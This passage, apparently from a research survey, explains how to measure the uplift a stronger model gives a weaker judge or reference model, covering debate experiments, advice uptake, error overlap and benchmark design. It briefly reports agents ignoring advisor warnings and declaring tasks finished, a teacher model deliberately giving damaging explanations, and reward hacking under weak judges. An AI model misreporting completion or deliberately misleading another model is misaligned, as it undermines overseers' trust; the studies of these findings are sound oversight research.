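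Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, on programming problems and on logic puzzles with grids of coloured cells. Software could check every answer, so the experimenters knew which verdicts were right. They compared several arms:

- *Direct answer:* The judge solves the problem itself.
- *Answer only:* The judge sees the problem and the stronger model's answer.
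- *Consultancy:* The stronger model also defends its answer.
- *Opening-only debate:* The judge sees the answer and one message from a critic, a second copy of the stronger model that may agree or disagree with it.
- *Full debate:* The stronger model and the critic both argue their case, with rebuttals.

The direct-answer arm measures how hard the problems are for the judge. The other arms measure how well the judge recognises a correct answer, using *macro-F1*, the average of its F1 scores for right and wrong answers. Each F1 score combines the share of answers in that category that the judge identifies with the share of its labels for that category that are correct. If 80% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 80% but a macro-F1 of 44%.

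The gain in the table is macro-F1 in full debate minus macro-F1 in consultancy. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts for which the judge checked the arguments itself.

| Stronger model / judge | Task | Direct answers: stronger model | Direct answers: judge | Gain from debate (points) | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
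| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% | 13% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% | 29% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |

Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions explained which judges benefited from debate better than the gap between critic and judge in direct-answer scores. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims. Qwen3.5-122B and gpt-oss-120B both scored 9 points higher than their judges on direct answers, but debate helped only the Qwen judge. The two conditions are a promising explanation but not an established one, because the study tested only five pairings.

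In two cases the critic was right, but the judge accepted the criticism in only one. In that case, a program had to build a tree with a given sum of subtree sizes. The critic pointed out that the program accepted impossible sums, and gave an example. The judge worked through the example, confirmed the error and rejected the program, which it had accepted without the critic. In the other case, the critic told the judge, gpt-oss-20B, that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrongly claimed that the code had a special case for zero, and accepted the program.

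These gains are not quite uplift as defined here, because the baseline judge had heard a one-sided defence of the answer. A persuasive defence can make a judge perform worse than it would with the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues found that part of the gain for the Qwen pairing on code came from an unusually low consultancy score. The gain shrank but remained significant when they gave the judge a simpler prompt. Comparing opening-only debate with the answer-only arm would show what the critic adds.

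The later rounds of debate made almost no difference. In the three pairings that benefited from debate, the opening round alone and the full debate led to the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which appears to cover the same experiments, therefore proposes a shorter procedure with one answer, one independent critique and one verdict.

Rebuttals may be more useful when the judge's verdicts train the debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports an experiment with a deliberately weakened judge. Training with this judge and a rebuttal led to nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttal thus partly made up for the weaker judge, although the paper calls the evidence tentative.

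### Offering help and using it

The gpt-oss judge received a correct criticism, but its performance did not improve. *Uptake* is whether a reference model requests, reads and uses help. A low uplift can mean that the advice was poor or that the reference model made little use of good advice.

Models often don't call on an advisor when they could. In the experiments of Sowietzki and colleagues, the coordinating model could consult the advisor up to four times per task but did so only 0.41 to 0.61 times on average. On the software issues, 77% of its requests came in the last third of the work. The requests were reasonably well timed, since performance was about as good with these few as with six times as many consultations at random moments. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, strong models also rarely consulted the advisor when they could choose when to do so.

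An agent that receives advice may still ignore it. Sowietzki and colleagues had a model classify the main cause of each failed run. Under ARIA, ignored advice was the main cause of 58% of the failures on software issues, or roughly 45 of the 150 runs in total. The classifier came from the same model family as the advisor and might have favoured the advisor's advice, so people checked 40 failed runs from four arms and agreed with the classifier on 35. Whenever the advisor's last message in a run they checked warned that the work was off track, the agent received the warning, changed nothing and declared the task finished.

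A model can also do worse by following all the advice it gets. In the experiments of Saha and colleagues, the teacher's explanation replaced the student's own reasoning, so the student had little chance to reject it. When the teacher deliberately chose the questions where it expected its explanations to do the most damage, the student's performance fell to chance level once the teacher had explained 60% of the questions. In the database test of *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, most of the harm came from general instructions that the small reference model applied where they did not fit.

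Models tend to ask for help when a task is hard, so it is misleading to compare the tasks where a model asked with those where it did not. In an invented example, a model can request advice on any of 100 tasks and does so on 40.

| | Passed without the offer | Passed with the offer | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks on which it asks | 8 (20%) | 12 (30%) | +10 |
| 60 tasks on which it does not ask | 48 (80%) | 48 (80%) | 0 |
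| All 100 tasks | 56 (56%) | 60 (60%) | +4 |

With the offer, the model passes 30% of the tasks on which it asks for advice and 80% of the others. The advice raises the pass rate by 10 points on the tasks where the model uses it, although these two figures alone could suggest that it lowers the rate by 50 points. Across all tasks, the offer adds 4 points. Medical researchers would call this the *intention-to-treat effect*, because it counts everyone who was offered the treatment.

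If the experimenter knows only that the offer adds 4 points and that the model asks on 40% of tasks, the effect of using the advice has to come from this equation:

effect of the offer = u × (effect where the model asks) + (1 − u) × (effect where it does not)

Here u is the share of tasks on which the model asks. If the offer changes nothing on the other tasks, the effect where the model asks is 4 / 0.4, or 10 points. But an offer can change a model's behaviour even on tasks where it doesn't ask. The instructions for requesting advice make the prompt longer and may distract the model. If this lowers the score on the other 60 tasks by 1 point, the effect where the model asks is 11.5 points. The instructions might also lead the model to check its work more carefully. If this raises the score on the other tasks by 2 points, the effect where it asks is only 7 points.

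Dividing by 0.4 also increases the uncertainty. If the 95% interval for the effect of offering help runs from 1 to 7 points, the interval for the effect of using it runs from 2.5 to 17.5, even if the assumption about the other tasks is correct. The result also can't be used to predict what would happen if a developer forced the model to consult the advisor on every task, because an advisor may have little to improve on the 60 easier tasks.

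The results of Sowietzki and colleagues show how much depends on this assumption. On the software issues, letting the coordinating model ask for advice raised the pass rate by 11.3 points. It made 0.41 requests per task, so at most 41% of the tasks involved a request. If the whole gain came from those tasks, advice raised their pass rate by an average of at least 28 points. That is possible, since the advisor alone scored 44 points higher than the agent. But the cost of a run also rose by $4.29, and about 20 requests at the average price would account for only about $1 of that. Either the advice led to longer work afterwards, or being able to ask also changed how the model worked on tasks where it made no request. The overall pass rates and costs cannot separate these explanations.

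Experiments on models allow a more direct check than most experiments on people. The experimenter can look up how often the model passes the tasks on which it asked for advice when no advice is offered. In the invented example, this gives 12 passes against 8. The comparison still makes the advice look less useful than it is if the model asks mainly when a particular run is going badly, because the unassisted runs of the same task include luckier ones.

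A better method is to decide at random whether to provide advice each time the model requests it. The experimenter can save the state of the run at that point, continue one copy with advice and another without it, and compare the results. Both copies have the same history, so the difference measures the effect of advice at the points where the model requests it.

Sowietzki and colleagues used a related method to analyse ARIA's training runs. During training, ARIA sometimes chose at random whether to consult, and the software recorded the probability of each choice. They compared decisions made in the same type of situation, weighting each by 1 divided by its probability. If ARIA had only a 5% chance of consulting in some situation, each consultation there counts 20 times, to represent the similar moments when it did not consult. The weights correct for ARIA consulting more often in some circumstances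 than in others.

The clearest benefit came just before submission. On software issues where the last output showed no error and the agent had not yet received advice, consulting raised the chance of success by an estimated 54 percentage points (95% interval: 15 to 85), so the true effect could be modest or very large. Across all situations, 11 of the 35 intervals excluded zero, compared with about two expected by chance.

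Some estimates changed direction depending on which outcome was measured. Late in the work on a software issue, after an error and earlier advice, consulting the advisor again lowered by 35 percentage points the chance that the next step would run without errors. It raised the estimated chance of eventually solving the issue by 23 points, although the interval for that estimate just included zero. Advice to rework a faulty repair may well cause new errors before it leads to a correct one, so an experimenter who measured only the next step could mistake useful advice for harmful.

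## Does a stronger model give better help?

Developers who need an assistant usually pick a model near the top of a ranking, and most rankings measure how well models do tasks on their own. Some of the experiments described so far support this choice. GPT-5.6-Sol, for example, solved the most programming problems alone and also wrote the most useful plans. But the small advisor trained on tax bills helped even GPT-5.2, so an advisor doesn't have to be very strong to help.

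### CentaurBench

Wongchamcharoen and colleagues built CentaurBench to measure how well a model does a task itself and how well it helps another model do it, using the same seven tasks for both. In automation mode, each model produces the finished work itself. In augmentation mode, it writes guidance for the reference model, a standard worker of lower ability, which then produces the work. The reference model also does every task without guidance. A panel of model judges compares the finished pieces in pairs, without knowing where they came from, using a rubric written for each task. The researchers repeated the procedure ten times.

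Models' rankings as workers and as helpers were only modestly correlated. On five of the seven tasks, the best worker was not the best helper. On three tasks, the worker ranked higher alone than with any assistant's help, and only one assistant's guidance was better than none on average. Wongchamcharoen and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to do the work only partly predicts the quality of its help.

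The count of five lost tasks is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose two assistants are equally matched, and well ahead of the rest, both at doing tasks and at helping with them. Small random differences then decide which comes first, so the winner at one loses at the other about half the time. Over seven tasks, this would produce five or more losses about 23% of the time, even if the models' ability to help perfectly matched their ability to do the tasks. The correlation between the full rankings is more informative because it uses every model's position.

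Luck is a less likely explanation for the three tasks on which the unaided worker did best. If guidance from all six assistants made no difference, the unaided worker would have a one-in-seven chance of coming first on each task, and only about a 7% chance of coming first on three or more of the seven tasks. Both chances would be higher with fewer assistants.

Ten repetitions make each task's result steadier but do not add tasks. If the seven tasks were a random sample of office work, three out of seven would be compatible with a true share from 10% to 82%. CentaurBench is therefore decent evidence that guidance from capable models can make a weaker model's work worse, but poor evidence about how often it does. Rankings also leave out the size of the differences, since an unaided worker can come first by winning 51% of its comparisons or 90%.

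All the helpers advised the same worker model, so their ranking partly reflects how well each helper's style suited that worker. If the worker had trouble following long instructions, thorough helpers would have scored lower than they might have with another worker.

Model judges are a further complication because they tend to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark other models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, graded with the key, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. The correlation between a judge's marks and the similarity of its mistakes to those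 of the marked model averaged 0.84. This is partly because accurate models resemble good judges, but a correlation between 0.35 and 0.65 remained for each of the nine judges after controlling for accuracy.

Hiding the models' names does not prevent this bias, because it comes from the content of the answers. In CentaurBench, the judges read the assistants' own work in automation mode, but in augmentation mode the same worker wrote every piece. A preference for similar models could therefore distort the automation ranking more than the augmentation ranking, which would lower the correlation between them. It is uncertain whether this happened, since marking exam answers differs from comparing two reports against a rubric.

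A small pilot with people found that the stronger assistant did help more. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported it in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, and the researchers randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the stronger Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight. People may benefit more reliably from a stronger assistant than a worker model that receives a single piece of text does, because people can question the assistant and discard its suggestions, but one task is too little to establish this.

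### Testing whether helping is a separate ability

An experimenter can test whether helping is a different skill from solving tasks alone by correlating several assistants' solo scores with their uplifts. If every assistant helps the same reference model on the same tasks, the baseline is the same for all of them. Subtracting it changes neither the ranking nor the correlation, so the experimenter could use the pairs' scores instead of the uplifts. The baseline is still needed to tell whether any of the assistants helps at all.

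A low correlation can arise even if the best workers are exactly the best helpers, because noise in either measure lowers it:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of solo scores × reliability of uplifts)

The *reliability* of a measure is the share of its variance across assistants that comes from real differences between them. If the assistants' true solo scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points, the reliability is 10² / (10² + 3²), or 0.92. Uplifts often vary less between assistants, because the same reference model has to use all the advice. If the true standard deviation of the uplifts is only 3 points, measuring them well takes much more data. The last column below gives the correlation an experimenter could expect to measure if the true correlation were 1.

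| Standard error of each uplift (points) | Reliability of the uplifts | Expected correlation with solo scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.49 |

With a standard error of 5 points, a perfect relationship would show up as a modest correlation. CentaurBench's modest correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how reliable its two rankings are.

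The experimenter can estimate reliability by splitting the tasks at random into two halves, calculating each assistant's uplift in each half, and correlating the two sets of uplifts. Half the tasks give a noisier result than all of them, and the *Spearman-Brown formula* adjusts for this. If the halves correlate at r, the reliability of the full set is 2r / (1 + r), so a correlation of 0.33 between halves means a reliability of about 0.5. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root in the formula above gives an estimate of the true correlation. In the third row of the table, for example, an observed correlation of 0.4 becomes 0.59.

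This correction cannot make up for having too few assistants. With eight assistants, an observed correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.86, so the true correlation could be moderately negative or strongly positive. With 30, the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.66. The correction widens these intervals further. Adding tasks makes each assistant's score more precise but does not increase the number of assistants.

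Another distortion works in the opposite direction. If a third of the tasks happen to be about tax law, an assistant that knows tax law will have both a high solo score and a high uplift. The experimenter can avoid this by measuring solo scores on one group of tasks and uplifts on another.

A better test is whether uplift on old tasks helps predict uplift on new ones more accurately than solo scores alone. The experimenter measures each assistant's solo score, then its uplift on two separate sets of tasks. Suppose that, across many assistants, solo scores correlate at 0.5 with the uplift on each set. If solo ability accounted for all the lasting differences in uplift, the two uplifts would correlate with each other at only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 0.28 if the solo scores had a reliability of 0.9. If they correlated at 0.6 instead, that would mean some assistants are consistently better helpers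 than their solo scores predict.

Such a result would not show what these assistants do better. They might explain more clearly, or they might include finished answers in their advice despite instructions not to, which would also raise the uplift on both sets. Researchers could check by reading the advice. The difference doesn't matter in practice to a developer, as long as the assistant could also work out the answers in actual use. Testing the advice on the developer's own tasks would predict its value better than a public ranking does.

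### What the assistant knows that the reference model doesn't

Even an excellent assistant can add little if it fails the same tasks as the reference model. Suppose the reference model alone gets 60 of 100 tasks right and the assistant gets 80. If their errors are *independent*, the assistant is equally likely to succeed whether or not the reference model does, so it solves 80% of the 40 tasks the reference model fails, or 32. If their errors are *nested*, the reference model fails every task the assistant fails. The assistant's 80 successes then include all 60 of the reference model's, so it solves only 20 of the tasks the reference model fails.

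| Tasks out of 100 | Independent errors | Nested errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 48 | 60 |
| Only the assistant right | 32 | 20 |
| Only the reference model right | 12 | 0 |
| Neither right | 8 | 20 |
| Score if the reference model copies the assistant | 80 | 80 |
| Score if it always picks the right answer when either has one | 92 | 80 |

Blind copying adds 20 points whether the two models' errors are independent or nested. With independent errors, copying corrects 32 wrong answers but replaces 12 right answers with wrong ones, so perfect selection between the two answers would add 32 points. With nested errors, perfect selection is no better than copying, because the reference model is never right when the assistant is wrong.

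A real reference model will choose the right answer in only some share q of its disagreements with the assistant. With independent errors, the models disagree on 44 tasks and the score is 48 + 44q. The reference model does better than it would alone if q exceeds 27%, but it beats copying the assistant only if q exceeds 73%, because the assistant is right in 32 of the 44 disagreements. With nested errors, the score is 60 + 20q, so a reference model that uses its own judgment can never score higher than one that copies. A model that is poor at telling good advice from bad should therefore copy a much stronger assistant.

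Goel and colleagues describe a measure called *error consistency*, which Geirhos and colleagues developed to compare image classifiers with people. It gives the overlap in errors as a single number:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_obs is the share of tasks on which the models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from independent models with the same accuracies. In the example, c_exp is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.56. With independent errors, c_obs is also 0.56, so k is 0. With nested errors, c_obs is 0.80 and k is 0.24 / 0.44, or about 0.55, the highest value possible for this pair. Only models with equal accuracy can reach a k of 1. A k of 0.5 would therefore mean almost complete nesting for this pair, but it would be only half the maximum for two equally accurate models.

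The score under perfect selection follows from k. The models disagree on a share (1 − k)(1 − c_exp) of the tasks. Adding their two accuracies counts the tasks that both get right twice and the disagreements once. Half that sum, plus half the disagreements, is therefore the share of tasks that at least one of them gets right:

score with perfect selection = (a + r) / 2 + (1 − k)(1 − c_exp) / 2

where a is the assistant's accuracy and r the reference model's. For the 60/80 pair, this is 0.70 + 0.22 × (1 − k), which gives 92% for independent errors and 80% for nested ones. At a k of 0.3, it gives 85.4%.

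These figures describe a choice between two finished answers, but advice can do more. An assistant might identify the right theorem but make arithmetic mistakes, while the reference model calculates reliably but can't identify the theorem. Neither solves the problem alone, but the reference model can solve it once the assistant names the theorem. In Farmanfarmaian's positive control, the model similarly had to combine numbers from different wrong solutions. Advice could therefore help the reference model solve some of the 8 or 20 tasks on which both models fail, so uplift can exceed the limit in the table.

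Advice can also help less, because the reference model may fail to carry out a correct plan for some of the 32 or 20 tasks that only the assistant solves.

Variation between single runs makes the two models look more different than they are, just as it inflates harm rates. Calculating k between two runs of the reference model shows how much overlap to expect from a model with exactly the same knowledge.

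### How much models' mistakes overlap

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. The difference matters for advice because an assistant that repeats the reference model's wrong answer makes the mistake look more credible, whereas a different wrong answer at least signals that something needs checking. Goel and colleagues therefore propose *Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement* (CAPA), which has the same form as k but compares the options the models choose.

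For a multiple-choice question, CAPA calculates the chance that two models choose the same option by multiplying the probabilities they give each option and adding the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. The expected agreement is that of two hypothetical independent models that are as accurate as the real ones and spread their wrong answers evenly over the other options. CAPA is 0 when the real models agree only as much as the independent ones would, and positive when they share mistakes. Because it uses probabilities, CAPA doesn't treat a 51% to 49% preference as a firm choice.

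Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty was not the main reason, since similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. If the pattern also holds for today's much stronger models, which the 2025 paper could not test, a strong assistant will have less knowledge that a strong reference model lacks.

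The same paper gives some evidence that overlap limits what one model can gain from another, although it tested retraining instead of advice. In 12 pairings on 15 tasks, a larger model learned from a smaller model's labels, as in the weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues. The larger model's accuracy rose more when the two models made less similar mistakes (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain). Much of this relationship reflected differences in accuracy between the two models, but a correlation of −0.35 remained after the analysis allowed for them.

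The average accuracies also show that real models' errors are much closer to nested than to independent. After training on correct answers, the larger models averaged 86.3% and the smaller ones 79.2%. Goel and colleagues put the ceiling at 89.2% if the larger model could also use everything that only the smaller one got right. If the averages are treated as results from a single test, the ceiling would be 86.3% with completely nested errors and about 97% with independent errors. The smaller models could therefore add about 3 points, compared with about 11 if errors were independent.

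Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured overlap more simply in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used results from two public leaderboards to calculate how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
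| Expected from random wrong answers | 12.7% | 33.3% |

In the nested version of the 60/80 example, both models fail 20 tasks, and a rate of 60% means the assistant would confirm the reference model's wrong answer on 12 of them. With independent errors, both models fail 8 tasks, and the assistant would confirm the wrong answer on about 5. The rate cannot show which version is closer to the truth, because it ignores how often both models are wrong. To find out how much an assistant could correct, an experimenter needs error consistency or the number of tasks that only the assistant solves.

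Random guessing is also a low baseline. Test writers include some wrong options because they are tempting, so two models might both choose one without having learned the same misconception from the same source. Two models will also agree on an answer that counts as an error if the answer key is wrong and both choose the right option. This should happen more often with accurate models.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, avoided multiple-choice questions. They used Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up, and measured errors in powers of ten, so that an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1. Fifteen open-weight models answered 529 such problems, each about 350 times in most cases. This allowed the experimenters to separate two parts of the error on problem j:

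error of one answer = average bias of the model + c_j + random part

The term c_j is the error the model repeats every time it tries that problem. For the typical model, differences in c_j across problems made up about 91% of the variance in its errors, and the rest varied between attempts. Averaging 30 answers from the same model therefore reduced its error by only 1.7%. On such problems, extra attempts by the reference model would take little compute to run as a baseline, but a good assistant would beat that baseline easily.

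Using a different model as the assistant helps only if its c_j differs from that of the model it is helping. Across the 105 pairs of models, the average errors on each problem correlated at 0.83. Part of this correlation comes from a few problems with extremely large or small answers, and part comes from a tendency, shared by all 15 models, to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. With that tendency removed, the correlation was still between 0.60 and 0.69, depending on the method. The experimenters flagged 5.5% of the problems as suspect, but removing them reduced the typical shared error by only about 5%, so faulty official answers were not the main cause of the shared error.

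Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the models revise their answers. In one arm, each model saw the answers of several copies of itself, and in the other it saw only its own previous answer. Error fell by about 1% in both arms, with no reliable difference between them. The copies made the same mistakes, so reading their answers helped no more than thinking again, as one would expect from an assistant whose errors match the reference model's. Because of a software fault, some models saw a misread version of their teammates' numbers, but excluding the affected teams did not change this result.

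Averaging the estimates of five different models of similar accuracy gave an error 6.6% lower than the average for teams made up of copies of each model. But the mixture did no better than copies of its best member. None of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly more accurate than the single most accurate model. A mixture's error depended almost entirely on its members' accuracy, and hardly at all on how much their errors overlapped.

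That favours choosing the stronger assistant over the more different one, at least when the models' answers are averaged. But averaging lets a weak model make a good estimate worse, and a reference model that can recognise a better argument would benefit more from differences between the models. The study also used small models, most with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and switched off their reasoning mode, so the balance between strength and difference might change for larger models.

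*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports similarly high figures for commercial models. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted the outcomes of 568 yes/no questions, and their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. The paper describes the three as "a single oracle with noise". This correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks, because each error is the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so every surprising event produces a large error for all three models at once. Two forecasters who both gave the true probability of every event would have errors that correlate at 1, although neither had made a mistake. Fortuna and Bertalanič handled a related problem by removing the shared trend, and an analysis of forecasts would need a similar correction.

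### Models from the same family

Choosing an assistant from another company may reduce shared mistakes, but studies disagree about how much. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company were more likely to choose the same wrong answer than models from different companies, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points on Hugging Face. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated job applicants, the effect of sharing a company was too small to distinguish from chance.

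Fortuna and Bertalanič found that errors were about as correlated between models from the same family (0.833) as between models from different families (0.825). The difference could easily be due to chance. Models of the same generation within a family were somewhat more alike, at 0.871 compared with 0.824, but that result needs confirmation because it is one of several comparisons among only 15 models.

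The two findings may be compatible. Kim and colleagues had more than 60,000 pairs of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and could detect small effects, whereas Fortuna and Bertalanič had 105 pairs, few of which shared a family. The measures also differ. Two related models may have learned to prefer the same wrong option on an exam question, while a poor estimate of an unfamiliar quantity may come from gaps in knowledge that nearly all models share. Goel and colleagues left out pairs from the same developer when they studied the trend with accuracy, so their results do not settle the question.

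Kim and colleagues estimate that on Helm, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average choose the same wrong answer about 13.5 points more often than two average models, compared with 2.2 points for sharing a company. Some pairs' errors overlap for no apparent reason. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection between them.

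The maker's name is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the overlap in errors. An experimenter can run each candidate assistant and the reference model alone on a few hundred pilot tasks, several times each, and count the tasks that only the assistant usually solves. An assistant with a slightly lower solo score may have the higher count. In the 60/80 example, an assistant that solves only 75 tasks, but whose errors are independent of the reference model's, would solve 30 of the 40 tasks the reference model fails. The assistant that solves 80 would solve 20 of them if it fails only tasks that the reference model also fails.

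## How far does a measured uplift carry over to other models, tasks and people?

An assistant that supplies what one reference model lacks may help another very little. *Augur* (2026) gave four models the same extra material, a simulation of how people would react to a product or policy change. In each of 50 cases, the models had to choose the category that matched the real outcome. GPT-5.2 rose from 46% to 66% with the simulation, while Opus fell from 84% to 80%. The simulation corrected 15 of GPT-5.2's answers and spoiled 5. If it had no real effect, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. Opus's loss of two cases could easily be chance, but with only eight wrong answers to correct, it could not have matched GPT-5.2's net gain of ten.

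### The same model in two harnesses

SkillsBench tested three models, each in both OpenHands and its own company's harness. Uplifts were larger on average in the company harnesses, but for different reasons.

| Model | Harness | Without skills | With skills | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | +15.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | +19.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | +11.1 |
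| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | +18.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | +19.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | +24.8 |

GPT-5.5 scored almost the same with skills in both harnesses. Its uplift was larger in Codex only because its baseline there was lower, so the larger uplift gives a developer no reason to prefer Codex. For the other two models, the baselines were close and the scores with skills were about 8 points higher in the company harness. Li and colleagues report that agents reliably open and use skills in some harnesses, but in others they acknowledge a skill and then don't use it. With 87 tasks, chance could probably explain any one of the three gaps in uplift, though all three are in the same direction.

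The uplift also depends on the field. Averaged over all 18 combinations of model and harness, it ranged from 9.7 points in mathematics and operations research to 28.8 in natural science. Part of that gap may come from the three tasks whose prompts left out a grading rule. If all three count as natural science, as their subjects suggest, the uplift on the other 11 tasks in that field averaged only about 16 or 17 points, close to the average for the whole benchmark.

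### Crossing assistants with reference models

An experimenter can separate the assistant's effect from the reference model's by pairing every assistant with every reference model. Each cell in this invented example gives the uplift in points over that reference model's own baseline.

| Assistant | Reference model X | Reference model Y | Reference model Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +22 | +14 | +3 | +13 |
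| B | +15 | +9 | +6 | +10 |
| C | +11 | +7 | +3 | +7 |
| Average | +16 | +10 | +4 | +10 |

Each uplift is the sum of four parts:

uplift = overall average + assistant effect + reference-model effect + interaction

The average gain from A's help is 3 points above the overall average of 10, and Z's average gain is 6 points below it. If these effects added up, A would raise Z's score by 10 + 3 − 6 = 7 points. The actual gain is only 3, so the *interaction*, the part specific to this pairing, is −4. An experimenter who tested only X would recommend A to everyone, although B appears to help Z more.

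Interactions are harder to measure than averages. With 200 tasks, the earlier rule of thumb gives a standard error of about 3.5 points for the difference between two assistants with one reference model. Assistant A leads B by 7 points with reference model X and trails it by 3 with Z, a change of 10 points. That change has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is only just large enough to be convincing.

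The design needs nine assisted arms and three baselines, which comes to 2,400 runs with one attempt per task. A second harness would double that, because every combination of reference model and harness needs its own baseline.

Even a full table is weak evidence about reference models outside it. If X, Y and Z were a random sample of the models a developer might use, the 95% interval for A's average uplift across all such models would run from −11 to +37 points. Adding more tasks would hardly narrow this interval, because most of the spread comes from differences between the three models.

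In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), three models judged the same debates between other models. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate judge whichever models were debating. Stronger judges also produced a wider spread of ratings for the debaters, so a weak reference model can make good and mediocre assistants look alike.

### An old reference model or a current one

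Keeping the same reference model for years makes results comparable over time. Suppose last year's assistant raises the reference model's score from 30% to 50%, and this year's raises it from 30% to 65%. The growth in uplift from 20 to 35 points comes entirely from the assistant. But developers may have stopped using the reference model, and it may not be able to use newer forms of help, such as a large folder of skills.

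Always using the current model as the reference matches what developers use, but the baseline changes with each new model. Suppose last year's model scored 30% alone and 50% with last year's assistant, and this year's model scores 55% alone and 70% with this year's better assistant. Measured uplift would fall from 20 points to 15, even though the pair's score rose. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described a similar "boiling frog" problem in studies of people, where a gradual shift in the point of comparison hides a large change in absolute capability.

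An experimenter can use both a frozen reference model and a current one. The frozen model, preferably with open weights so that no provider can withdraw it, is used to track changes in the assistants, and the current one to estimate how much their help raises performance now. When the experimenter replaces the current model, testing the old and new ones with the same assistants shows how much of any change in uplift comes from the replacement. CentaurBench has only one worker model, so it cannot isolate this effect.

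### Parts of a job and the whole job

A large uplift on one part of a job may barely change how often the whole job gets finished. Suppose a report takes three steps, and the reference model completes them 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, with success on each step independent of the others. The model then finishes 9% of reports. Help that raises success on the second step from 50% to 80% adds only 5.4 points to the share of finished reports. The same 30-point uplift on the last step would add 13.5 points to that share.

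*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends measuring success at several points along a procedure, which would show where the work gets stuck. If a study tests only one procedure, finding no uplift on that route to a harmful goal does not rule out uplift on untested routes, as an expert told Paskov and colleagues.

People also change what they work on once they have help. In a May 2026 note, METR distinguishes three measures of uplift that treat this change differently. All three are ratios of time or value, unlike the differences in pass rates used so far.

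METR's example is an engineer with an eight-hour day who writes documents and *pull requests* (proposed changes to a program's code). Each takes an hour without AI. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer spends four hours on each kind of work with or without AI, so AI raises the day's output from four pull requests to eight, while the number of documents stays at four.

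| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | Time for the earlier output, without and with AI | 8 hours / 6 hours, or +33% |
| Uplift in value | Value of a day's output, with and without AI | √(4 × 8) / √(4 × 4), or +41% |
| Uplift on new tasks | Time for the later output, without and with AI | 12 hours / 8 hours, or +50% |

The middle row assumes that the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests. A different assumption about value would change the figure. METR shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the three measures come in this order:

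uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The first measure is the lowest because it leaves out the benefit of shifting work toward tasks that AI has sped up. The last is the highest because it counts all the time the work would have taken without AI, even though some of that work might not have been worth that much time. METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if someone does it only because AI has made it faster.

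The three measures can differ widely. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, they are 67%, 124% and 200%.

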